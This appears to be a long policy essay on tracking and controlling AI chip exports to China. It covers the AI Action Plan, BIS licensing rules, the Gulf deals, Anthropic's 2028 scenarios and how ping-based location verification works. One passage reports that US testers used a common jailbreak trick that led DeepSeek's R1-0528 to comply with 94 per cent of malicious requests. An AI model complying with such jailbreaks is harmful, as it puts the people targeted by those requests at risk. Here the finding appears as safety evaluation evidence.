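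There are also many chips to track. About 20 million had shipped by late 2025, and 0.5 per cent of them, or about 100,000, would be enough for one of the largest training runs of 2024. A tracking system could therefore account for 99.5 per cent of chips and still miss enough for a major project, if one buyer got all the missing chips.

AI chips are in one respect easier to control than enriched uranium, because they become outdated. Stolen chips soon fall behind newer ones, so a smuggler has to keep finding more, whereas stolen uranium-235, with a half-life of about 700 million years, stays dangerous indefinitely. Because chips are replaced quickly, a security feature introduced now could also be in most of the world's working chips within several years.

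Klyman and Piliero's main objection is that inspectors can tell peaceful nuclear activity from preparations for a bomb, but AI has no comparable line between peaceful and harmful uses. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries on roughly that basis. The same AI system, however, could help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. An inspector who found every chip where it should be would still not know what its owner was doing with it.

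Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects more bluntly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, he told a Stanford class that a billion people have Nvidia's processors and that he recommends them to his family, which he would not do with atomic bombs. He was answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang's point is weaker against *Superintelligence Strategy*, which compares chips to the raw material for a bomb. Most of those billion people also cannot own AI chips, because far too few exist. But ordinary businesses do use AI chips for everyday work, and every check on a chip burdens them somewhat.

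In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) doubt that chips are scarce enough to control. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. Smugglers already evade chip controls on a large scale, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to learn to make good substitutes. The memory shortage suggests that this will take China longer than they imply, but a cartel that lasts five or ten years is still much weaker than the one for uranium.

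They also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even one old bomb changes how others treat it, whereas AI becomes gradually more useful. They offer this as another reason to drop the comparison, but it also makes imperfect tracking more worthwhile. An inspector who lets through enough uranium for one bomb has failed, but one who stops half the smuggled chips still halves the buyer's compute, which is the kind of partial success that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind.

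The comparison is weakest for the people *Superintelligence Strategy* most aims to stop. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but a single server can run many of the models that companies release for anyone to download. Klyman and Piliero note that models one generation behind the best are often released this way, and that removing their safeguards is cheap. A cult like Aum Shinrikyo would need one dangerous model and perhaps eight chips, which it could rent or buy under a false name. An inspector is unlikely to notice eight chips among the 20 million to be monitored.

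*Superintelligence Strategy* treats compute security as one layer among several. It also proposes an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, and stronger protection for weights that companies keep private. The paper accepts that nonproliferation will not hold forever, and it urges governments to use the delay to stockpile protective equipment and make power and water systems harder to attack. Without the limits on weights, tracking chips would do little against a small group, though it would do more against a government that needed hundreds of thousands of chips.

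### The same idea in Washington

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, promoted *Superintelligence Strategy* in Washington as a way to "ensure U.S. leadership". In *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, published later that month, it told the White House that the country had a narrow window to "stay ahead in the race".

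By September 2025, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was presenting chip tracking as a way to protect an American lead. Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* supports a bill that would make companies verify where their exported chips are. It argues that the United States leads China because it has more and better chips, with five times China's AI supercomputing capacity. It estimates that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese companies wanted 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20s. When the Action Fund formally endorsed the bill in March 2026, it gave smuggling to China as the reason and did not mention terrorists.

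Two days before the September argument came out, Hendrycks and Khoja listed location verification among the measures that rival powers could use to reassure each other. The same software can serve that purpose and help keep chips away from China, but it would be hard to do both at once because China is unlikely to trust a system that the United States built to restrict its access.

The Action Fund has also dropped the idea of chips that disable themselves. In *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction* (December 2025), it rejects kill switches, stresses that the bill does not require them, and promises that a chip with location verification would keep running as designed even after somebody moved it. This should make the proposal easier for Nvidia and its customers to accept, and it removes the danger that an attacker could turn off American data centres. But if the chips in the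 Singapore example reached China, the seller could only report them missing and refuse to deal with the buyer again, and the chips would keep working for the smuggler's customer.

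## America's AI Action Plan: location checks and wider exports

The White House included location checks in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, but did not ask for chips that disable themselves. The official summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, begins with "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which the administration intends to win. This aim differs from that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who feared that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage.

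The plan's three "pillars" are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The first two deal largely with cutting regulation and building data centres, power plants and chip factories. Chip tracking appears in the third, a few paragraphs after a proposal to sell more American AI abroad. The administration wanted the United States to have the world's most powerful AI systems and proposed no limit on their capabilities, so it did not need tracking to enforce one.

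### What the White House recommended

The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan bases its two enforcement recommendations on the claim that advanced compute matters to both the economy and new military capabilities, and that the United States should therefore deny it to foreign adversaries.

The first recommendation is that the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" to make sure the chips are not in "countries of concern".

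The second is for Commerce to work with intelligence officials in a new effort to enforce chip export controls around the world. They would follow technical developments in AI compute to avoid missing any country or region where chips were being diverted. Commerce could then increase end-use monitoring (checking that buyers are using goods as they promised) in countries with a high risk of diversion. The White House emphasized countries where BIS has no export control officer.

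The word "explore" commits the government to very little. The three offices could meet with Nvidia a few times, decide that location verification was impractical, and still have done what the plan recommends. The White House chose no method, set no deadline and proposed no penalty for a company whose chips turned up in China. It also didn't define "countries of concern", although BIS's chip rules suggest the term probably means Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.

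Even if the government went ahead, the check would be fairly easy to pass, because a chip would only have to be outside certain countries. Somebody could move it from an approved data centre in Malaysia to an unapproved one nearby, and it would still pass. Intelligence agencies might notice such a diversion, since they can find out who owns a shell company. The White House also used a firmer verb, "establish", for their part of the work.

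Still, the plan gave official backing to an idea that had come mostly from think tanks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had recommended exploring location verification when the White House asked for public comments. Its paper *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* lists this among the priorities that the administration adopted.

### Selling the whole stack

The administration also wants to export the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to any country willing to join an American alliance. It argues that countries that cannot get enough American AI will come to depend on America's rivals. This gives the United States a reason to ship far more chips abroad, but larger shipments would leave smugglers more chips to steal or divert.

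The Biden administration's Diffusion Framework would have managed that risk with quotas. Without special approvals, most countries in its middle tier could have imported about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. At worst, smugglers would have taken all of them to China. If one of these countries could now import 500,000, the United States would have to keep 90% of them from reaching China just to match that worst case.

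Tracking is supposed to make the larger sales tolerable. A quota turns away honest buyers along with smugglers, while tracking lets honest buyers keep buying and gives the government a chance to cut off a bad customer before the next shipment. But tracking alerts BIS only after a chip has reached China, whereas a quota limits the loss in advance, even if BIS never learns of any smuggling.

The White House also recommended pressuring allies to adopt American controls and not "backfill", or sell China what American companies are not allowed to sell. If they refused, the United States could use tariffs or extend its own rules to their products.

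President Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out, including one to promote exports of the American AI stack, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. The Commerce Department now invites groups of companies to propose complete packages, and other agencies can help the chosen groups with diplomacy and finance. The plan requires the resulting deals to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards" but does not specify them.

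By July 2026 Commerce had received 78 applications to its AI export program, three times its internal estimate (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Officials worried that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for the work. In November Commerce chose 33 consortia and offered them priority export reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, which American agencies now use in place of "AI" under an executive order. The term covers ordinary AI products, including those Commerce promotes through what the International Trade Administration calls the main national gateway for these exports (*National SI Center*, 2026).

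In June 2026, Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could become a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. They want the administration to use it for economic statecraft. If they are right about the danger, the government is also wasting a chance to improve tracking. A buyer who wants priority review or American finance might agree to regular inventories or location checks in return, but Commerce has to ask before it approves the deal.

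### Rules since the plan

BIS's rules since July 2025 have relied mainly on licences and questions to customers. The clearest example is the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register that opened the way for H200 sales to China. To get a case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order;
- the chips are not for military use;
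- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and has described its physical security;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment.

The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims, but it does not track them to China. BIS did not require location checks for any chip after delivery. However, it reserved the right to confirm the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", so it could ask for location checks in a particular case.

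BIS explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to stop companies based in China from training advanced models on American chips in other countries. Data centres and exporters must therefore investigate their customers, including who owns them. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies once a data centre, or a set of linked ones, supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s.

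A location check would not help BIS enforce that threshold, because a chip stays where it is when it is rented out. BIS has to know who the customers are and how much compute each one uses. The rule exempts services that only recommend products or posts, so a data centre may also have to know what its customers are computing.

Location matters more to the rule's other main provision, the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. BIS exempts American companies there if the exporter files reports, which suggests BIS trusts those companies to keep hold of their chips. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a worse status under American export rules. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and promised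 to promote American technology worldwide while protecting it from misuse.

Some of the practical work on tracking has happened outside the plan. Members of Congress have proposed a bill to require location verification, Nvidia has written its own tracking software, and American officials have hidden trackers in some shipments.

### Staff and money

The plan calls for more monitoring abroad, which requires staff. In June 2025, the month before the plan, BIS had 12 export control officers overseas and hoped to have 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Even 30 officers could not visit many data centres in a year, because they also monitor buyers of other controlled goods.

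The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Much of the recent money went to controls on Russia and to a new office for securing communications technology. The auditors also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time.

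The administration asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, up from the $235 million Congress enacted for 2026, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). The request would fund 1,077 positions. *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 additional enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers to assess products for licensing and testify in court. The U.S. Government's budget for fiscal year 2027 describes the investment as the largest in the bureau's history. Some of the money would go to import investigations, which are unrelated to chip smuggling.

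The 290 agents and 23 support staff would cost nearly $152 million, or a little under $500,000 each. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that they would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* gives this some support, reporting that export enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and brought in $192 million in penalties. But fines are a poor measure of success, because an agent who stops a shipment of chips at the port may collect nothing, and a large fine can mean that the chips reached China years ago.

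A senior BIS official also complained that the fines were too small to deter anyone. The maximum was about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal sale, whichever was greater. A smuggler who expects BIS to catch fewer than one sale in three may still expect to profit after paying fines of twice the value, especially at the prices Chinese buyers will pay. Better tracking would raise the odds of getting caught, so it could make the existing fines more effective.

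### The Gulf deals

The Persian Gulf is the largest test of selling chips widely and relying on security terms. In May 2025, days after the administration dropped the Diffusion Framework, President Trump announced AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on a visit to the region. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, would build a campus of data centres drawing up to 5 gigawatts. News reports described a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import as many as 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

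The Emirati government promised to align its national security rules with America's and to protect the technology against diversion. In November 2025, Commerce approved the first large direct sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Commerce did not say whether these included location checks.

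Reporting requirements may achieve most of what tracking can at sites like these. The sites are few and enormous, and an American company with chips in Abu Dhabi keeps its own inventory and answers to American courts. G42 also has a strong reason to comply, because it wants next year's chips. A company that risks losing a supply of 100,000 chips a year would need a very good price to smuggle a few thousand, while small resellers in Southeast Asia have much less to lose.

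Remote use by Chinese companies is the harder problem in the Gulf. Under the November 2026 rule, existing data centres that serve them above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days to keep doing so. The deals also do not address Aschenbrenner's objection that a host government could seize the machines.

### Licensed sales to China

The administration's policy towards China has moved away from the plan's language about denying compute to adversaries. By mid-July 2025, about a week before the plan came out, the administration had told Nvidia it would license sales of the H20 chip, which it had restricted in April. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China.

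Nvidia deliberately made the H20 weak at the arithmetic that dominates training, though it is good at running finished models. The H200, which Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers, is strong at both. BIS's January rule allows review of chips that score below 21,000 on its measure of processing performance. That includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X but excludes Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips.

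The government's share also rose. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and under the new arrangement the chips enter the United States before they go to China. AsiaOne reports that they are subject to a 25 per cent tariff on entry. This route lets the American laboratory test them, and it avoids a legal problem with the H20 arrangement, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

BIS also limited the quantity. For each type of chip, the total computing power sold to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s in the United States, it could sell one million to China. The limit covers only declared exports, so smuggled H200s add to China's total. A chip bought in the United States and then smuggled out would even raise the limit, because it would count as an American sale. Without some means of tracking, BIS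 cannot tell whether China has more chips than the limit allows.

Licensed sales also complicate the location check that the White House had proposed. As long as almost all sales of a chip to China are illegal, a signal from Shanghai is enough to raise suspicion. Once some buyers there have licences, BIS has to check each chip's identity against a list of lawful sales. It also has to find out whether the buyer still has the chip, and its officers need Beijing's cooperation to visit a Chinese data centre.

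BIS may not have used all the scrutiny its rule allows. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that officials before the Trump administration had rubber-stamped licences for sensitive technology. Four months later, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026) reports that other agencies sometimes objected. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the approvals covered several hundred thousand chips and that some buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies it says assist the Chinese military. That list does not by itself prohibit exports.

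In the end, Beijing limited H200 sales more than Washington did. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese companies had American licences but hardly any chips had been delivered. The following month, Beijing began admitting small numbers under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

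A full allowance would have given one company as many chips as the largest American training runs used when Harithas compared the two countries in 2025. The 10,000 chips that companies actually got are still useful, but they are a tenth of that number.

### Denial and dependence

These decisions reflect two theories of how to stay ahead of China. Under the denial theory, the United States should keep advanced chips out of China because compute is what Chinese laboratories lack. The plan's passage on enforcement follows this theory. Under the dependence theory, the United States should sell China enough chips to keep it from building a rival industry. Lutnick put the second theory bluntly in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, though he would sell them only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

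America's AI Action Plan aims to have allies rely on American technology before they come to rely on Chinese technology. The H20 and H200 decisions applied the same reasoning to China.

Supporters of dependence note that most AI developers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, so moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and testing much of their code. As long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei has fewer customers to help it find and fix faults. Nvidia can also spend the income from these sales on its next generation of chips. If relations worsened, the US government could stop the sales, and Chinese companies would have to switch quickly.

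The theory works best if American chips replace Chinese ones, but at present they mostly would not. Because of the memory shortage, Huawei cannot meet existing demand. If Chinese companies buy 100,000 H200s, Huawei will probably still sell every chip it can make, and China will have 100,000 more chips. The theory will become stronger if Chinese memory production catches up and Huawei has to compete for customers.

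Beijing's behaviour is a second problem for the theory. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips, but their government has overruled them. Making the chips attractive to companies such as Alibaba does not make the Chinese government ignore the risk that the United States will cut off supply, particularly when American officials describe dependence as the goal.

Denying chips to China has the drawback of guaranteeing Huawei a market, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to use Huawei's tools and help improve them. But Beijing's import limits have the same effect, so the United States would not avoid it by selling more freely. For the next few years, while memory chips are scarce, denial seems the better way to protect a lead in compute.

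The choice between denial and dependence affects what tracking is for. Under denial, the task is to find any advanced chip that has entered China and trace its route, so a check that identifies the country is a good start. Under dependence, many chips are supposed to be in China, so tracking has to separate licensed chips from smuggled ones, keep them away from the military, and show that the newest chips have stayed out. A smuggled H200 does relatively little harm to this strategy because its user stays on CUDA, although the government loses its tariff. A smuggled Blackwell chip is a failure under either strategy.

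Tracking can also deter the customers that a strategy of dependence needs. On 31 July 2025, eight days after the plan came out, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The regulator may have wanted a pretext to favour Chinese suppliers, but a Chinese bank or ministry could reasonably worry about a processor that reports its position to an American company. That worry would not harm a strategy of denial, since the United States would not want the sale in the first place.

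## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios: closing loopholes to hold a lead of one to two years

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants the United States to deny China chips instead of selling it enough to keep it dependent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in the capabilities of the best models if they acted quickly. The company described the lead at the time of writing as "at least several months." The plan depends on catching smugglers, but the paper never mentions chip tracking.

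### Two versions of 2028

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls by 2028. Well-funded enforcement hinders smuggling, and Chinese chipmakers remain years behind because they cannot get the best tools or the servicing those tools need. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. Anthropic compares the advances it expects in 2028 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released in April 2026 that could find and combine software flaws without human help. If American labs released an equally striking advance in 2028, China would not have its own version until 2029 or 2030.

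In the scenario Anthropic fears, Washington leaves the loopholes open or sells China more chips, and Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. Anthropic thinks China could still gain the advantage by adopting slightly weaker models faster in its economy and army. It could also win customers in poorer countries, where Huawei and Alibaba would run cheap data centres on older chips. China could spare those chips because its own companies would be using American ones, whether licensed, smuggled or rented. American chips would then help Chinese firms compete with the exports that the AI Action Plan promotes.

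Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic's two scenarios are not the only possibilities. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate despite having strong cloud companies. Money matters as well as chips, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China might therefore stay well behind even if Washington leaves the loopholes open, or stay close by copying American methods even if Washington closes them.

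### Why a lead in compute might grow

Chinese labs have talented researchers, cheap electricity and plenty of data, and the United States can do little about any of these. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who runs national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

Anthropic argues that finding better methods itself takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments. This is its reply to skeptics of export controls, who often argue that a shortage of chips will force Chinese researchers to find cleverer methods. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements, each of which makes all its chips more productive. A lead in compute would therefore produce a lead in methods, and so a longer lead in models. The effect should grow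 as AI models take over more of the research, since a lab will then need chips to run those models as well as their experiments.

Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but Aschenbrenner's figures allow a rough check. He expected the size of the largest clusters and the efficiency of methods each to roughly triple every year, which together would multiply a leading lab's effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) by about ten a year. A study Anthropic cites estimates that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times China's compute. At that rate of growth, a Chinese lab with equally good methods and an eleventh of the compute would be about a year behind. It would be two years behind only if its methods were also about a tenth as efficient as the Americans'. The upper end of Anthropic's range therefore depends on American labs keeping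 their methods secret, as Aschenbrenner wanted.

Faster research alone would not lengthen the lead. If labs multiplied their effective compute by a hundred each year instead of ten, the same Chinese lab would be only about six months behind, because it too would be improving faster. For the lead to grow in months, the American advantage in methods would have to grow even faster, which is hard if China can copy those methods.

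### How Chinese labs stay close

Chinese models are only several months behind American ones, which is surprising if compute matters as much as Anthropic believes. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese labs get American chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad, and copy American models through distillation. It cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres.

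Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A company can do this with its own models to make a cheaper version. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing it to American models by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts, collecting the answers and training their own models on them. The labs get much of the benefit of the original research at a fraction of the cost. China's Ministry of Commerce calls the accusation groundless, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

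Ding lists Chinese labs' dependence on distillation among the paper's unfounded assumptions. But his main objections are that a crackdown could hurt American developers and that Anthropic is poorly placed to call for one, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it pirated half a million books. Neither objection shows that Chinese labs could keep up without distillation.

A location check could expose smuggled chips but not rented ones. It would not help against distillation either, since anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. As Anthropic argues, cutting off chips would also hamper distillation, because a lab still needs compute to train on the answers. But distillation appeals to Chinese labs because it needs less compute than original research, so a chip shortage would hamper it less.

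### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic asks Washington to close three loopholes: smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It proposes "tightening controls and ramping up enforcement budgets" but does not give a budget figure. It also leaves out location verification, although Congress was already considering a bill to require it. The paper does not explain how officers would find smuggled chips, even with a bigger budget.

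Anthropic suggests passing a law to make clear that distillation is illegal, and helping American labs share what they learn about attacks with each other and the government. It also wants the Trump administration to keep promoting American AI abroad. As with the AI Action Plan, that would put more chips within reach of smugglers, so it matters more that the paper doesn't mention chip tracking.

Washington has since done part of this, with BIS's rule on remote access and the request for a bigger BIS budget, but it has also kept licensing H200s for Chinese buyers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

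### Would a longer lead make AI safer?

Anthropic argues that a close race with China would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate AI. A large lead would leave room for caution, much as Aschenbrenner hoped the United States could "cash in" part of its lead. Anthropic also thinks a large lead would give the United States more influence over AI safety in China, and so the best chance of productive talks.

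The paper's evidence is mostly about Chinese labs. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. When testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese labs also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

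These are reasons to prefer that American labs stay in front, but they do not show that the labs would take more care if they were further in front. Even in the scenario Anthropic hopes for, several American labs share the frontier, and a two-year lead over China would not stop Anthropic from losing customers to OpenAI. Ding also doubts that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors makes a race more dangerous in some conditions and less dangerous in others. But that result concerns the number of competitors, not how far ahead the leader is.

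### Slowing down in late 2026

Amodei tied caution to the lead most directly in September 2026, when he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI progress so that safety work could keep up, without giving up the American lead. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of Chinese projects. By that rule, every smuggled chip that officials stop gives American labs a little more time for safety work. Amodei also said that his measures against China would widen the lead over "the next 3-5 years", which extends well past 2028.

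In November, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects.

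This delay was less closely linked to the lead, as Amodei gave safety as the reason for it. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also repeated that the United States should seek agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead, but a much smaller part of a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Repeating the legal wait for each new model could use up much of the present lead if Chinese labs did not have to wait too.

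Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even the lead Anthropic hopes for would be too short. His forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. The group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and trying to hold a lead only if negotiations fail.

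### Who gains from the plan?

Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect the company from Chinese open-source models, which compete with Claude on price and performance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when it called for the race to slow down.

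Other AI companies have used the race with China in similar ways. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Less than two months later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which lists Wang as an author, warned against a race for dominance.

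Anthropic's interest in export controls doesn't make its view wrong, and the company has given up some sales for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by groups based in China, and Chhabra told the Senate that no other leading AI company had done so. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and Jensen Huang was defending his own company's business when he mocked Amodei's comparison of chip sales with selling nuclear weapons. The better evidence for Anthropic's view comes from executives at its Chinese competitors, some of whom have blamed export controls for their shortage of compute.

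### Will controls speed up Chinese chip making?

Ding warns that export controls may push China to build an independent chip industry and rearrange its supply chains so that later controls no longer work. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* predicts that restrictions will give American companies only "a handful of years".

Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, through programmes such as Made in China 2025. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei's output, already tiny compared with Nvidia's, halves relative to Nvidia's in 2027. Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that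 importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, selling chips to China would not keep it dependent on them.

As with Aschenbrenner's plan, much depends on when AI transforms national power. Ding notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and argues that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to change armies and economies. Ding accepts that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development, and in September Amodei said this had been happening since the summer. Armies and companies may still take years to adopt what the labs produce, and the longer they take, the more Ding's warning matters.

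### Would China still talk?

Beijing may not want to cooperate with a country that openly aims to hold it back. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking China's cooperation on safety while trying to widen the American lead. In a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser doubts that China will enter talks after Amodei has called it a "grave danger".

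Bauschard worries that Chinese leaders who saw an overwhelming American lead coming might go beyond refusing to talk and move against Taiwan or American AI projects while they still could. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared much the same, whereas Anthropic expects such a lead to deter aggression.

Ding adds that tighter chip controls could make it harder to use checks built into chips to verify a future AI agreement, which is also a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal. He concedes that the controls might be worthwhile despite this.

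Some evidence suggests that talks and controls can coexist. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But Washington was licensing H200 sales to China that year, so the hotline is weak evidence that Beijing would cooperate if the United States cut off chips as completely as Anthropic wants.

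## How location can be checked by timing a signal

The leading proposal for catching chip smugglers is delay-based, or ping-based, location verification. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

Researchers first developed timing methods for other purposes, such as checking where a cloud company keeps its customers' data. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed one for AI chips in 2024. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, compared several ways of locating a chip and favoured timing. A later technical outline with the same title drew on interviews with seven professors to describe how the system would work in practice.

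### From a time to a distance

The trusted server, or landmark server, stands at a place its operator can prove. It might be a machine rented from a cloud company. In its simplest form, a check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has just generated, and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that the manufacturer gave to that chip alone.
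3. The chip sends the signature back.
4. The server notes when the signature arrives and confirms that it came from the right chip.

The chip has to sign the server's challenge, because otherwise any computer in Malaysia could answer for it. The challenge also has to be new each time. If it weren't, a smuggler could have a chip in China sign it in advance, and an accomplice in Malaysia could return the signature as soon as the server sent the challenge.

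The time on the server's clock covers the journey out and the journey back. The chip can therefore be no farther away than half the distance light could travel in that time:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and a signal must reach the chip and return, so each millisecond of response time allows for at most 150 km of distance. Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, and the chip answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of the server, an area that includes peninsular Malaysia and parts of Indonesia but not China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer in under about 17 milliseconds.

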